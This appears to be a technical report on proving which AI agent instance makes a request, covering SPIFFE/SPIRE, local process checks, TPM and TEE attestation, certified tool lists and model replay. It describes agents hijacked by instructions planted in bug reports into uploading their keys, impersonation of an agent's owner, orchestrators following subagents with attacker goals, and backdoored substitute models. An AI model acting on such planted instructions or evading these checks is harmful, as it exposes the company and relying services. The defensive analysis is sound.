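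A companion draft, the IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), lets the operator publish a description of its bot using the same fields as a Client ID Metadata Document. The website can tell whose domain the description came from, but it accepts the description itself without checking it.

To avoid sharing one key among its 50 instances, the company could list 50 keys in its directory, one for each process. But it would still only be asserting that key 17 exists in only one process, and that this process is the one testing or releasing a particular package. An assurance scheme can reserve a tier for agents identified by their organisation's word.

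### When another agent reads the label

An orchestrator is an agent that divides a task among other agents, called subagents, and decides whose answers to use. It typically sees a label naming the model each subagent runs on. In *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested how much these labels influence the orchestrator's decisions. They built 1,890 tasks, each with four subagents, and gave one of the four a risky goal, such as following an attacker's instructions. They then showed the orchestrator true labels, false labels or no labels. They used eight models as orchestrators, including GPT-5.6-Sol and Kimi-K3, in various pairings with three harnesses, and obtained 27,826 usable runs.

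Labels indicating whether a subagent belonged to the orchestrator's model family had the largest effect. The orchestrator obtained the risky subagent's response in 25.9% of tasks when the labels were true and 74.6% when they were reversed.

Labels may not account for all of that rise. Each scenario has 63 tasks, which matches the number of combinations of seven ways of showing identity, three risky goals and three rules about how many subagents to consult. Each combination therefore seems to have only one set of subagents, so the models behind the labels can change when the labels do, as happens in all three paired examples that Mao and colleagues print. An orchestrator can also obtain a risky response without following it. With the family labels reversed, the orchestrator followed the risky response in 25.3% of tasks, up from 18.1%, which is a much smaller increase.

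Orchestrators still acted on the risky response in 72.0% of cases where another subagent contradicted it, averaged over the 16 combinations of model and harness. This figure includes runs with true labels and runs with no label, so it is better evidence that orchestrators stick with a bad choice than that false labels cause bad choices.

In tests with one orchestrator, Minimax-M3, proving that the labels were genuine raised the score for harm in the final workspace under all three harnesses. The largest increase was from 17.6 to 24.1, and the smallest was 0.2. Mao and colleagues attribute this to the proof making the labels more credible. A genuine label shows which model a subagent runs on, but in these tests the danger came from the subagent's instructions. Hiding the labels improved 20 of 24 measurements, although the harm score still rose slightly under two of the three harnesses. These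 results don't make a strong case for hiding labels to prevent damage, but they do count against treating a verified brand as evidence of good behaviour.

### Checking identity outside the model

Ash's owner could have left the identity check to the harness. The harness would store Chris's Discord user ID, and ordinary code would compare it with each message's sender ID. The harness would let the model use the tools for shutting down the system or deleting its files only if the two matched. An impostor might still persuade the model that they were Chris, but the model couldn't carry out the order. Writing the ID into the model's instructions is weaker, because the model has to compare the IDs correctly each time, even while somebody is trying to talk it out of doing so.

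Persistence also favours the attacker when the model is the judge. Take an invented rate at which a model rejects 95% of impersonation attempts, and suppose that each attempt in a new channel is independent of the others. An attacker who makes 20 attempts will succeed at least once with probability

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%

A comparison of two user IDs gives the same answer on the twentieth attempt as on the first.

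Models do sometimes judge well. In another of Shapira and colleagues' tests, a researcher tried more than 14 variations on messages disguised as system commands, and the agent refused them all, replying that "fake authority tags don't grant authority". The model's judgement is also useful when the outside check can't detect a problem. If a thief takes over Chris's real Discord account, the user ID will match, and the model may be the only component that flags a request to delete everything as unusual for Chris. That is a good reason to let the model refuse requests that pass the check, but not to let it approve requests that fail it.

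### Where a stated name is enough

A stated name is enough when every process able to use the name already has the permissions that go with it and mistakes are easy to correct. For example, a scheduler inside a company can send a bug report to "instance 17" because that is the name on its list. If the name is wrong, the report goes to another coding agent and somebody resends it. A package registry can likewise accept any name from a program that downloads a public package, since it would give the file to anyone.

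Names in logs are useful for the same reason. An engineer who wants to know why a test failed can search for "17" and find the right run, and nobody has had a motive to falsify the label. But an instance that was trustworthy when it started may not stay that way. If a planted instruction takes control of instance 17 and it starts labelling its log entries "23", the engineer will first examine the wrong process. The harness should therefore write the label itself and keep the log where the model can't edit it.

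## Attested identity: the platform vouches for the instance it started

Even when the harness writes the label "17", the package registry has no evidence beyond the company's claim that the label is correct. Attested identity adds signed evidence, usually from the platform that started the process. The platform inspects the process and certifies what it finds.

A company could instead give each process a secret at start-up. Whatever delivers the secret must then recognise the right process before that process has any credential. Engineers call this first secret "credential zero", according to Vega's *SPIFFE/SPIRE Security Self-assessment* (2020). A platform can do without it by getting information about the process from the operating system and the cloud provider rather than from the process itself.

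### How SPIRE issues a certificate

SPIFFE is an open standard for naming running software and proving those names, and SPIRE is a program that implements it. A central SPIRE server signs certificates, and a daemon (a background program) on each machine hands them out. SPIRE's documentation calls this daemon an "agent", but it is not an AI agent.

An administrator first writes a registration entry. According to SPIFFE's *Registering workloads*, the entry contains the name to grant, called a SPIFFE ID; one or more selectors, which are properties the process must have; and a parent, which is the machine or group of machines where the process may run. In Vega's example, a payment service gets its ID only if it runs on an Amazon machine in a particular security group, in the "payments" section of the cluster, under the account "pay-svc", and from a specific container image. SPIRE requires every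 selector to match, according to Edera's *Workload identity with SPIFFE and SPIRE*, so a process that meets only three of the four conditions gets no ID.

SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* describes what happens next on an Amazon machine:

1. The daemon starts, obtains a document from Amazon that identifies the machine, and sends it to the server. The server asks Amazon whether the document is valid and looks up further details, such as the machine's tags.
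2. The server gives the daemon a certificate of its own, along with the registration entries for that machine and no others.
3. The daemon requests a certificate for each of those entries and keeps the signed certificates in a cache.
4. A process asks for its identity through a socket, a connection point for programs on the same machine. It presents no password and doesn't need to know its own name.
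5. The daemon gets the caller's process ID from the operating system's kernel, then looks up properties such as its user, group and file path.
6. The daemon compares these properties with the selectors and returns the matching certificate.

The process also receives the certificate's private key. According to Vega, the daemon generates this key on the machine, so it never crosses the network. Certificates last an hour by default, and the process can collect a new one before the old one expires. SPIRE can also issue signed tokens, but anyone who intercepts a token can reuse it, so SPIFFE recommends certificates wherever possible.

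The process needs no starting secret, but something must still vouch for the machine, as Amazon does in the example. If no platform can identify the machine, an administrator can give the daemon a join token, which is a single-use secret. The daemon also needs the server's public keys in advance, or it could send its evidence to an impostor.

According to Vega, one of the project's goals is that every workload be "continuously verified for integrity", but the selectors support a narrower claim. A user or account shows how the platform launched the process, and an image ID covers the files in the container image. If the harness downloads its standing instructions at start-up and calls a model over the network, the company can replace the instructions and the model without changing the image, and instance 17 would still get the same certificate.

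### When 50 copies get the same name

One agent configuration may run as thousands of processes, and Otsuka and colleagues write that workload identity distinguishes them. However, SPIRE's default IDs don't do this on Kubernetes, software that runs containers across many machines in units called pods. According to SPIFFE's *Identifiers*, each pod's default ID consists of the organisation's trust domain, the pod's namespace (a named section of the cluster) and its service account. If the company runs its 50 coding agents as 50 pods under one service account, all 50 have the same SPIFFE ID.

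SPIFFE intentionally defines a workload as one piece of software deployed for a single purpose, possibly with many running instances. This definition suits a web server, where any copy can answer any request, but the registry needs to tell instances apart when instance 17 may publish and instance 18 may not.

Two instances with the same ID might still have different keys. Copies on different machines get their keys from different daemons, but the documentation is less clear about copies on one machine. Vega describes the daemon generating a key when a container asks for an identity, whereas *SPIRE Concepts* describes it returning a certificate from its cache. The pkg.go.dev code documentation for a modified copy of SPIRE describes a cache of signed certificates for each registration entry. This suggests that two pods matching the same entry on one machine receive the same certificate and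 key. If so, the registry couldn't tell them apart even by comparing keys.

The company can add more specific information:

| Addition | What it distinguishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The pod's name in the SPIFFE ID | Pods running at the same time | A later pod may reuse the name |
| The pod's unique identifier (UID) in the SPIFFE ID | One pod from all others, past and future | Which process or task inside the pod made the request |
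| A separate key for each process | Requests from two processes, if neither can read the other's key | What the process is supposed to be doing |
| A signed grant naming both the key and the task | Permission for this release from permission for another | Whether the process kept to the task |

Some products make the first two easy. SPIRL's *Default SPIFFE ID templates* shows how an administrator can replace the default pattern with one that includes the pod's name, and lists the UID among the available fields. Edera runs software in isolated environments called zones, and offers a selector for a single zone's ID. That selector matches every caller in the zone, so it identifies one agent instance only if the company puts one instance in each zone.

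Naming individual instances makes the registry's rules harder to write. A pod's UID doesn't exist until the pod starts, so nobody can add it to a list of approved publishers beforehand. The registry could approve every ID that begins with the company's release-agent path and log the full ID, which would let it trace and block instance 17 alone. But every instance under that path would have the same publishing permission, so the company would have to put the test-writing instances under another path. Limiting permission to one package or one release requires the task grant in the last row.

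### What agent products and standards identify

TapPass, an agent product, accepts SPIFFE certificates, according to its *SPIFFE / SPIRE* documentation. For each request, TapPass takes the certificate from the encrypted connection, validates it, and compares the SPIFFE ID with a list of allowed IDs or prefixes. It then maps the ID to its own name for the agent and uses that name in its audit records. The documentation's example ID ends in the service account "chat-bot". That ID identifies a deployment, because a second chat-bot pod under the same account would have the same ID.

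According to Bernstein's *spiffe workload identity* page, each agent's ID includes a fingerprint of the Bernstein installation, so agents from two installations don't share a name. The administrator computes the ID Bernstein will expect for an agent and registers it with SPIRE before the agent asks for a certificate, so the ID seems to belong to a standing agent within one installation, not to each copy that starts. SPIRL's ID can name one running pod, but only if the administrator chooses a template that does this. Claude Tag's identities are broader than any of these, since all the threads in a channel share one.

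The IETF's workload identity group, WIMSE, is working on standards that would let different systems accept one another's credentials. *Heterogeneous Credential Verification for Workload and Agentic Systems* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an individual draft by four Huawei employees, refers to the group's drafts on an architecture, a credential format and a method for proving possession of a key. It describes a request in which an agent presents one credential for "the agent software itself", another for the authority of the person or organisation behind it, and tokens that limit what it may do. Some deployments would add evidence about the state of the machine. The draft describes the first credential as being for the software, so identifying instance 17 would still require something specific to the running copy.

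When an agent sends several credentials together, an attacker who controls a point along the route but can't forge the evidence about the machine may remove it and hope the registry accepts the rest. Jiang and colleagues therefore propose a digest of the whole set, signed by the sender where possible, so that the recipient can tell whether a missing credential was removed or never sent.

The recipient also has to use the identity it has verified. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* warns against trusting a name that a framework copies into a header, and instead takes the agent's name from the certificate used to open the connection, but this requires a sidecar, a helper process that runs next to each workload. The storage, policy and audit systems each write the identity in a different form, so the design keeps a fixed mapping between the forms that lets an investigator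 follow one agent through all three systems.

This works only as far as the encrypted connection extends. If a load balancer decrypts the agent's traffic and opens a new connection to the registry, the registry receives the load balancer's certificate instead of the agent's. SPIFFE allows a signed token here, but it carries the reuse risk already mentioned. Requiring a fresh proof of possession with the token reduces that risk.

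### Finding an agent by its process

The same approach works on a single laptop without certificates. The tool Thrum lets coding agents on one computer exchange messages. According to Thrum's *Local Security Model*, its daemon accepted any agent name in a request as genuine before version 0.9.0. A script in an unrelated folder could send a request under the coordinating agent's name and delete that agent's entire message history.

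Thrum's daemon now accepts connections only from the user who started it. The daemon gets the caller's process ID from the kernel, finds that process's working folder, and searches upward for the repository that contains it. Each agent normally has its own worktree, a separate working copy of the repository, which it registered earlier. If the folder is in a registered worktree, the daemon uses the agent name recorded for that worktree and refuses a request that claims a name from another. It repeats this lookup for every request. Callers outside all registered worktrees can use only 32 operations, nearly all read-only.

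Thrum's command-line program also walks the operating system's process tree, the record of which process started which. As Thrum's *Agent Identity & Registration* explains, the program starts with its own parent and climbs until it finds an agent program such as Claude or Codex, then looks up that program's process ID in a set of local identity files. This helps when an agent has moved into another agent's folder, which used to make Thrum send messages under the wrong name without warning. However, the THRUM_NAME environment variable takes priority over the tree when Thrum chooses an identity file, and a process can usually set its own environment variables.

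Even a correct match may not identify a particular instance. When the process recorded in an identity file has died, Thrum writes the next matching process into the same file. A name therefore belongs to a role that several processes may fill in turn, and an investigator also needs Thrum's session records to tell which one sent a message.

### Who can defeat a local check

Thrum and SPIRE both ask the kernel who is calling, so the same four kinds of local actor matter to both.

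| Actor on the machine | Thrum | SPIRE |
|---|---|---|
| A process belonging to another user | Can't connect to the daemon | Gets only an identity whose selectors it matches |
| Another process belonging to the same user | Can pass by working in the agent's worktree | Can pass if the selectors specify only a user or group |
| A command the agent runs | Can pass in the agent's worktree | Can usually pass if it runs in the agent's container |
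| An administrator, or an attacker with the same powers | Can falsify any of the evidence | Can obtain any identity the server allows on that machine |

Thrum's documentation acknowledges the second case indirectly. If a script fails the new check, the documentation advises running it from the agent's worktree. Where several agents share a worktree, the daemon lets a caller choose any name registered there. The *Security & privacy* page for oxtail, a similar messaging tool, states explicitly that another process run by the same user could forge any field in oxtail's message files.

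An attacker may also be able to make the lookup fail. If Thrum can't find the caller's folder, perhaps because the process has already exited, the daemon accepts the name in the request, as it did before version 0.9.0. Jiang and colleagues instead propose that a recipient must not treat an undetermined result as valid. Their rule is safer, but a legitimate short-lived process will sometimes have to try again.

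Giving each agent its own user account would help considerably. *The Linux Kernel threat model*, in the kernel documentation, describes the kernel's job partly as sharing a machine among several local users and keeping their data confidential. With separate accounts, the kernel keeps instance 23 out of instance 17's files. If all 50 instances run under one developer's account, they depend on whatever separation the developer adds, such as containers. SPIFFE also depends on this separation, because it assumes that one workload can't steal another's credentials and leaves it to the operator to prevent theft.

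On Linux, the kernel records the caller's credentials when a socket connects and does not update them for each message, as a D-Bus project report, *document the assumption that makes our use of credentials-passing secure*, explains. An ordinary process therefore can't get a message accepted by sending it and then turning into a more privileged program. But a process that inherits an open connection can send messages under the identity of the process that opened it.

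The third row of the table is a particular problem for AI agents because much of their work is running commands. Suppose instance 17 follows instructions in a bug report to request its certificate and key and upload them to a stranger's server. The request comes from the right container under the right account, so it passes the SPIRE daemon's checks. The stranger can then act as instance 17 until the certificate expires. The company can prevent this theft by giving the key to a proxy outside the container and blocking the agent's access to the daemon, much as Claude Tag keeps credentials out of its sandboxes. Instructions in a bug report could still hijack the agent.

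### Checking the model, tools and prompt

*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (Nguyen and Husain, 2026) describes a system meant to check an agent's model and instructions, which SPIRE's selectors don't cover. ATI checks a caller's key and certificate, then compares the agent's model, one of its tools and a hash of its system prompt with approved values. It also applies fixed rules to each tool call and keeps a signed log.

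The evaluation of ATI used a simulation of eight universities, each with its own certificate authority and a team of five agents. The security tests used two of the universities and tried 14 attacks on agents running five models, including GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-8B. A full set of trials for one attack ran five wordings three times on each model, for a total of 75. Five judge models voted on whether ATI or the agent had stopped the attack. The judges agreed on 96% of their votes, although four of them were also models under test.

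With all the protections on, the share of attacks stopped rose from 43% to 84%. Nguyen and Husain filled in some of the values for three attacks by reasoning about how the checks work. Across the other 11 attacks, which they ran in every configuration, the rise was from 40% to 80%. The attestation check accounts for these changes:

| Attack | Stopped before the check was added | Stopped with the check |
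|---|---|---|
| Someone replaces the model | 0% | 100% |
| Someone replaces a tool | 81% | 100% |
| Someone alters the system prompt | 27% | 100% |
| An attacker hides instructions in data | 52% | 52% |

The first row shows that observing an agent's answers is a poor way to discover a swapped model, because the substitute, GPT-3.5-Turbo, did the work and nothing in the agent's behaviour stopped it. The 100% figures are less informative, because ATI refuses a request when the current value differs from the approved one, and it differed in these attacks. None of the attacks tried to give the check a false value.

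Nguyen and Husain describe the checks as "simple comparisons and hashes done in the same process, not signed reports". They argue that a signature would add nothing, because no separate party produces the measurement. Omitting signatures is reasonable for a simulation, but it means they tested a configuration check rather than attested identity.

The simulation also checks the agent that is about to answer a request, inside the organisation that receives it, whereas the package registry needs evidence about the agent making the request. ATI checks once, where a request enters, and doesn't check other agents the request reaches later. It recognises the approved tool by its module and function names, so someone could probably avoid detection by editing the code and keeping both names.

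A separate software package from the same project is closer to what the registry needs. The caller's organisation writes the approved model, tools and prompt hash into the agent's identity token, the caller's machine signs a report of what it is currently running, and the recipient compares the two. The experimental results don't cover this package or show how much time signed reports would add. All the checks together took about 174 microseconds for a request with one tool call, mostly to verify the caller's signature and certificate. The attestation comparison took only 0.2 microseconds, and it didn't include the prompt hash.

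### What a compromised host can falsify

The SPIRE daemon and the kernel it queries run on the same machine as instance 17. An attacker who gains administrator rights on that machine can make a malicious process appear to have the right account and image, or take keys directly from the daemon. With ATI's package, the attacker could run a different model while the machine signs a report containing the approved values. Nguyen and Husain acknowledge that their system can't detect this, and suggest protecting the measurements with hardware such as a TPM or TEE.

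SPIRE limits the damage from a compromised daemon, because the server gives each daemon only the entries for its own machine. Suppose the company gives its 50 instances individual IDs and runs ten on each of five machines. If each entry names one machine as its parent, an attacker who compromises one daemon can obtain ten identities. If every entry names the whole group of five, which is convenient when Kubernetes may start a pod on any of them, the attacker can obtain all 50. With the default Kubernetes naming, all 50 instances share a single identity, and the attacker can obtain that.

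Short-lived certificates help against a thief who copies a key and then loses access to the machine, since the key stops working within an hour under SPIRE's default. An attacker who keeps access can collect each new certificate as the daemon renews it. To stop this, the company has to make the server stop signing for that machine, and existing certificates may still work until they expire. The attacker can't extend them, because the server's signature covers the expiry date. In ATI's simulation the signature doesn't cover that date, so anyone who can alter a certificate could make it last longer.

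A break-in at the SPIRE server is worse. Vega writes that an attacker with access to its database could register new processes or add their own keys to the set that services trust. Either change would let the attacker create identities throughout the trust domain, including for machines they have never reached.

The company already has these powers over its own systems. It runs the server and writes the registration entries, so it can give instance 17's name to any process it likes. The registry can still benefit from accepting the company's certificates, because a stolen password is then not enough to publish. The certificates can also stop instance 23 from posing as 17 if the company keeps the two apart. But if the company is lying, its certificate gives the registry no better evidence than its own statement would. A cloud provider running the server could offer stronger evidence if the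 provider, rather than the company, decided which process received which name.

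## Attested identity backed by hardware

Hardware attestation puts part of the evidence outside the company's control, in a chip made by another firm. The chip signs a record of the software that started, using a key that neither the company nor its administrators should be able to extract. The record consists of measurements, which are cryptographic hashes of software or configuration. Somebody later compares each hash with an expected value.

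### How remote attestation works

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (RFC 9334), a 2023 IETF document by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, defines the usual vocabulary. The attester, here the machine running instance 17, produces evidence about itself. The verifier checks the evidence. The relying party, here the package registry, decides what to do with the verifier's result. The verifier also needs the chip's maker to vouch for the chip's keys, and somebody to supply reference values, which are the measurements to expect.

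For a request to publish, the procedure could go like this:

1. The machine starts. Each layer of software measures the next one before running it, and the hardware keeps the results.
2. The registry sends a nonce, a random number that it has never used before.
3. The hardware signs the measurements together with the nonce. Engineers call this signed evidence a quote.
4. The verifier checks that the chip's maker has vouched for the signing key, that the nonce is the right one, and that the measurements match the reference values. It sends its result to the registry.
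5. The registry applies its own rules to the result and accepts or refuses the package.

In an example from Birkholz and colleagues, code in read-only memory measures the bootloader, the bootloader measures the operating system's kernel, and the kernel can then measure an application. The whole chain depends on the first component, so its designers make it hard to change. The chain may not extend to an AI agent. If it stops at the kernel, the quote shows that the machine started the right operating system but gives no information about the harness.

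Besides nonces, RFC 9334 allows timestamps and epoch identifiers, markers that a shared source sends out at intervals, to show that a quote is new. But a new quote can still contain an old measurement. The hardware may be signing a hash that it recorded when the software loaded three weeks ago, and the nonce doesn't trigger a new measurement.

One organisation can fill several of these roles. If the company runs the verifier, it can approve its own machines, and the registry again has to trust the company's word. A registry that wants independent evidence has to run the verifier itself or choose who does. The company could still supply the reference values, since the registry may only want to confirm that the release agent is running the build the company approved.

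### What a TPM does and what a TEE does

A trusted platform module (TPM) is a security component that stores keys and measurements. It doesn't inspect anything itself, as Birkholz and colleagues point out, so other software has to feed it the hashes. The TPM keeps them in registers that software can add to but can't simply overwrite. Each addition replaces the register's value:

new value = hash(old value, new measurement)

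The final value therefore depends on every component that started and on their order. If an attacker replaces the bootloader, the genuine code that runs first records the replacement's hash. The malicious bootloader can't then restore the register to the expected value, because it would have to find an input whose hash produces that value.

A TPM protects its own keys and registers, but not the software whose measurements it records. If someone exploits a flaw in the genuine kernel after start-up and alters the harness in memory, the registers don't change, so the next quote still passes verification.

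A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area that protects running code and can sign a report of the code loaded into it. Intel SGX protects part of an application, while Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine. Amazon's cloud has a similar product, Nitro Enclaves.

| | TPM | TEE |
|---|---|---|
| What it signs | Measurements that other software fed to it | A measurement of the code loaded into the protected area |
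| What it protects | Its own keys and registers | The code and data inside the area |
| What the machine's administrator can still do | Alter the agent after it starts | Stop the agent, or feed it false input |

### Tying an action to a quote

The registry has to decide about one particular release, but a quote describes a machine. Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, connects the two by putting a hash of the action's outcome into the quote. He starts from an action evidence package, a signed record of what an agent did, who authorised it and what the outcome was. The agent's own software writes this record, so a company could swap the model and still produce a record whose signatures are all valid.

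In Sokolov's experiment, a simulated start-up added measurements to four TPM registers, one of which held a digest representing the model. The software then combined a hash of the recorded outcome with the verifier's nonce, and passed the result to the TPM as extra data for the quote. The TPM signed the extra data and the register values together. Sokolov tried four cases:

| What the verifier received | Verdict | Reason |
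|---|---|---|
| A new quote from a machine in the expected state | Attested | The signature was valid and the registers matched |
| A new quote after a different model digest had gone into the register | Contested | The signature was valid, but the registers didn't match |
| The first quote again, in reply to a new nonce | Expired | The nonce check failed |
| The first quote with a forged outcome | Rejected | The outcome no longer fitted the signed data |

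The contested case is the most useful of these because the action record shows a properly authorised action, and only the register shows that the model is the wrong one. Sokolov gives authorisation a separate verdict (authorised, unauthorised or indeterminate), so there are nine possible combinations with the three platform verdicts. The experiment covered only three because its record was always authorised.

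The replayed quote and the forged outcome seem to fail the same check, since the extra data contains both the nonce and the outcome. A registry might not be able to distinguish the two failures, but it should refuse the release either way.

The experiment shows that the steps fit together, which is all Sokolov claims for it. The TPM was emulated in software on a developer's workstation, so no hardware protected its keys. The model digest was a stand-in rather than the hash of a real model file, so the experiment didn't test how to measure a large model as it loads. The verifier, also a stand-in, checked the signature, the nonce and the registers, but not whether a chip maker had vouched for the key.

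Even a real TPM would sign whatever extra data the software passes to it, so a compromised harness could submit the hash of an outcome that the model never produced and receive a valid quote. The quote shows only that some program with access to the TPM committed to this outcome while the registers held those values. Concluding that the model produced the outcome requires trusting that the measured software is unaltered and reports outcomes accurately. Running the model again may not confirm this, because a model that chooses its words partly at random can give a different answer to the same input.

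Verifiers also need a common format for reporting results, or each registry will have to support every verifier's own format. An IETF draft called Attestation Results for Secure Interactions (AR4SI) is meant to let relying parties apply consistent policies to a mix of hardware and verifiers, according to its abstract in *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts*. It has four tiers. "Affirming" corresponds to Sokolov's "attested", while "warning" and "contraindicated" both correspond to "contested". "None" means the verifier makes no claim, so a registry shouldn't treat it as a pass. "Expired" has no matching tier because it concerns the age of the evidence, not its contents. Sokolov describes this mapping as provisional because the draft is still changing.

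### The Agent Authenticator

Ganesan's Agent Authenticator (November 2026) applies hardware attestation to coding agents' credentials. Nobody had fully implemented it by then, so there are no figures for its speed or ease of use. Its security analysis is informal.

The design treats the model-driven process, and everything it starts, as untrusted. A separate daemon holds the keys in secure hardware and signs on the agent's behalf. The harness reads the name of the service the agent has reached from the live encrypted connection and passes it to the daemon, so the model can request a signature but can't choose the service named in it. If a bug report leads instance 17 to an imitation of the registry, the daemon has no key for the imitation's address. Browsers protect passkey users in much the same way.

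To register an agent, the daemon creates a key for one service and produces an attestation that includes the service's nonce. A person then reads a plain-language version of a mandate and signs it with their own passkey. The mandate names the agent's key, the services and actions it may be used for, the actions that need fresh approval, and an expiry date. It also sets a minimum assurance level, a label that tells the relying party how strong the proof behind the credential is:

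| Level | Where the key is | What protects the agent's code |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | In software | Nothing in particular |
| AL1 | In the platform's key store without hardware isolation, or the agent has only a cloud workload identity | The platform's ordinary controls |
| AL2 | In dedicated secure hardware, such as a TPM | The platform's ordinary controls |
| AL3 | In a TEE | The TEE, which also measures the harness |

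A SPIRE certificate on its own would probably count as AL1. With these levels, the registry can write a rule such as "publishing requires AL2 and human approval" without studying every vendor's attestation format. But if the registry receives only "AL3", it can't tell which make of TEE is involved, so it can't exclude one that researchers have just broken and has to rely on the verifier to lower the level. Ganesan limits what is sent because detailed hardware evidence would let different services recognise the same machine and link its activity.

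Each signature also includes the counter, which exposes a cloned key when two copies use the same number. The counter matters most at AL0 and AL1, where the key is easier to copy. At AL2 and AL3 the hardware should prevent copying, so a repeated number would suggest that the hardware had failed. However, if an agent signs two requests at nearly the same time and number 42 arrives before number 41, a registry that strictly requires numbers to arrive in order will revoke a genuine key.

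On a developer's laptop, the design typically reaches AL2. The hardware can keep a thief from copying the key, but most desktop operating systems can't attest which process asked for a signature, so the daemon checks that it launched the process. An attacker with administrator rights on the laptop can defeat that check, but Ganesan's threat model excludes such attackers. In the cloud, the hardware releases the keys only after the environment's measurement matches the expected one, and each credential lasts for a single task. In either setting, a hijacked instance can still use its key for whatever the mandate allows without fresh approval.

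### What changes after the measurement

A TEE measures code as it loads, but much of what determines an agent's behaviour arrives later. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) used this in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*. They wanted to let a developer prove that an agent's response had gone through a particular guardrail, a program that checks an agent's inputs and outputs, without revealing the agent itself. They ran an agent called OpenClaw in a Nitro Enclave. The enclave measured an open-source wrapper program containing the guardrail, and the wrapper then loaded the developer's private agent.

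For each response, the wrapper requested an attestation containing the wrapper's measurement and a hash, d = Hash(x, r), where x is the user's input and r is the response. A user can calculate the measurement from the published code and the hash from the conversation. Because the wrapper's code is public and measured, the user can also see how it computes d. This removes the weakness of a TPM that signs any extra data it receives, provided the wrapper has no flaw that lets the agent interfere.

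Jin and colleagues changed a line of the guardrail's code in 10 trials, a byte of the attestation in 100, and the response in another 100. Verification caught every change. Guardrail checks and responses took 25% to 38% longer than without a TEE. Producing an attestation took 98 milliseconds, and checking one took 5. The enclave needed a machine that cost $0.192 an hour instead of $0.0104, mainly because the whole guardrail system had to fit in memory.

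A delay of a tenth of a second per release would easily be acceptable for a registry, but less so for an agent that makes many small requests. Sharma (2026), in *Ethical Hyper-Velocity (EHV)*, assumes that each remote attestation takes at least 200 milliseconds. His design, for agents in regulated industries, therefore repeats the check only once every 60 seconds in its healthcare example and reuses the stored result in between. He hasn't tested the design on production hardware.

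In Jin and colleagues' system, the developer can rewrite the private agent's prompt between responses without changing the measurement. The agent might also disable the guardrail if it can run commands inside the enclave. Jin and colleagues suggest allowing only prompts, not executable code, to load after the measurement. A coding agent works largely by running commands, so under this restriction it would have to run them outside the enclave.

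Even a working guardrail makes mistakes. In these tests Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, recognised only 54% of the unsafe examples. A malicious developer can also study the open-source guardrail to find wording that gets past it. Jin and colleagues therefore warn against presenting their proof as a proof of safety.

### Tools added after certification

*Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) examines agents that change after an issuer has certified them. In one example, an agent certified to write code and run unit tests later adds a web browser from a plugin marketplace. The agent's program hasn't changed, so a TEE would report the same measurement as before, and an ordinary certificate would remain valid.

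Zhou's certificates contain a hash of the agent's tool list, which gives each tool's identifier, version, code hash and permissions. Whenever the agent asks for access, the verifier recomputes the hash from the current list and refuses if it differs from the one in the certificate. Computing the hash for 100 tools took about 52 microseconds.

The main test used five agents, with real calls to Claude models and seven tool calls in each run. Zhou's whole system, which also keeps a signed log, added about 10 milliseconds to a run of about 60 seconds. It raised no false alarms in 90 normal runs. It detected all seven attacks that Zhou tried, including an added tool and a tool whose code had changed, while OAuth alone detected none. Most of these attacks broke a rule that the system was built to check, so the result is stronger evidence that the checks work as written than that they would stop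 an attacker who looks for ways around them.

The shell, a tool that runs any command it receives, is the obvious way for a coding agent to get around the limits of a certified tool list. Once the list includes a shell, the hash stays the same whatever commands the agent runs. Zhou acknowledges this, and also deliberately leaves the agent's memory and conversation out of the hash because they change constantly. An instruction that an attacker planted in instance 17's memory would therefore not affect its certificate.

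The verifier also needs an accurate copy of the current tool list. Zhou's algorithm takes the list as an input, and a compromised harness could supply an outdated one. With a TEE, the measured harness could compile the list itself and put the list's hash into the quote, so an attacker couldn't substitute another list without changing the harness or breaking the TEE.

Frequent updates make the scheme awkward to run. Ten tools updated weekly would require about 520 certificate operations a year. Zhou suggests certifying a range of versions, such as any 2.x version of a search tool, and renewing short-lived certificates automatically. Either could let a malicious update through if nobody examines the new version first.

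### Models on somebody else's server

Many agents call their model over a network, so measurements of the agent's own machine don't cover the model. In Jin and colleagues' experiment, the agent used GPT-5.1 through an outside service, and the guardrail's model also ran elsewhere. The measured wrapper fixed where the requests went and could check the service's certificate to confirm that the right company had answered, but it couldn't establish which model that company had used. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) describes the same limit for a trusted computer that fetches a weather report. The computer can prove which website the report came from, but not that the report is accurate.

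A model provider could run the model in its own TEE. For cases where it doesn't, Zhou proposes replay, which means running the declared model again on the recorded input and comparing the outputs. Zhou tested this on nine models from seven providers, using the setting that makes their output most repeatable. On average, two outputs from the same model had the same character in 54% of positions, compared with 11% for outputs from different models.

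Individual models varied widely around the average. Claude Haiku 4.5 matched itself in 99% of positions, but Kimi K2.5 did so in only 17%. The best single cut-off for separating same-model pairs from different-model pairs was 15%, so an honest operator running Kimi K2.5 would often be wrongly flagged as running a different model.

Replay also needs a lot of tests to catch a rare deviation. Suppose a substitute model gives a noticeably different answer to a fraction p of prompts. The probability that it passes n independent tests is

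(1 − p)^n

With 50 tests, a substitute that differs on more than about 9% of prompts has less than a 1% chance of passing, but one that differs on one prompt in a thousand passes about 95% of the time. When Zhou trained hidden triggers into three small open models, replay caught at least 90% of the substitutions in every configuration, because the training had also changed the models' ordinary answers. Zhou leaves open whether a more careful attacker could avoid changing those answers.

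### Secret code and identical copies

A matching hash is informative only if somebody knows what the hashed program does. Anyone can read Jin and colleagues' wrapper and compute its measurement. If the company's harness is proprietary, the registry can check whether the hash matches a version an outside auditor has examined, or at least whether it has changed since last month. The tool hashes in Zhou's certificates are weaker for closed-source tools because they cover only the public description (the name, version and interface), so the supplier can change the code without changing the hash.

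The company's 50 coding agents are identical copies, so they all produce the same measurement. To distinguish them, the code inside each TEE can generate its own key pair and put the public key in the quote's extra data. The quote then shows that the holder of that key was running the expected build. Sharma also ties the TEE's measurement to the token for an action, so that another process on a compromised machine can't reuse the token.

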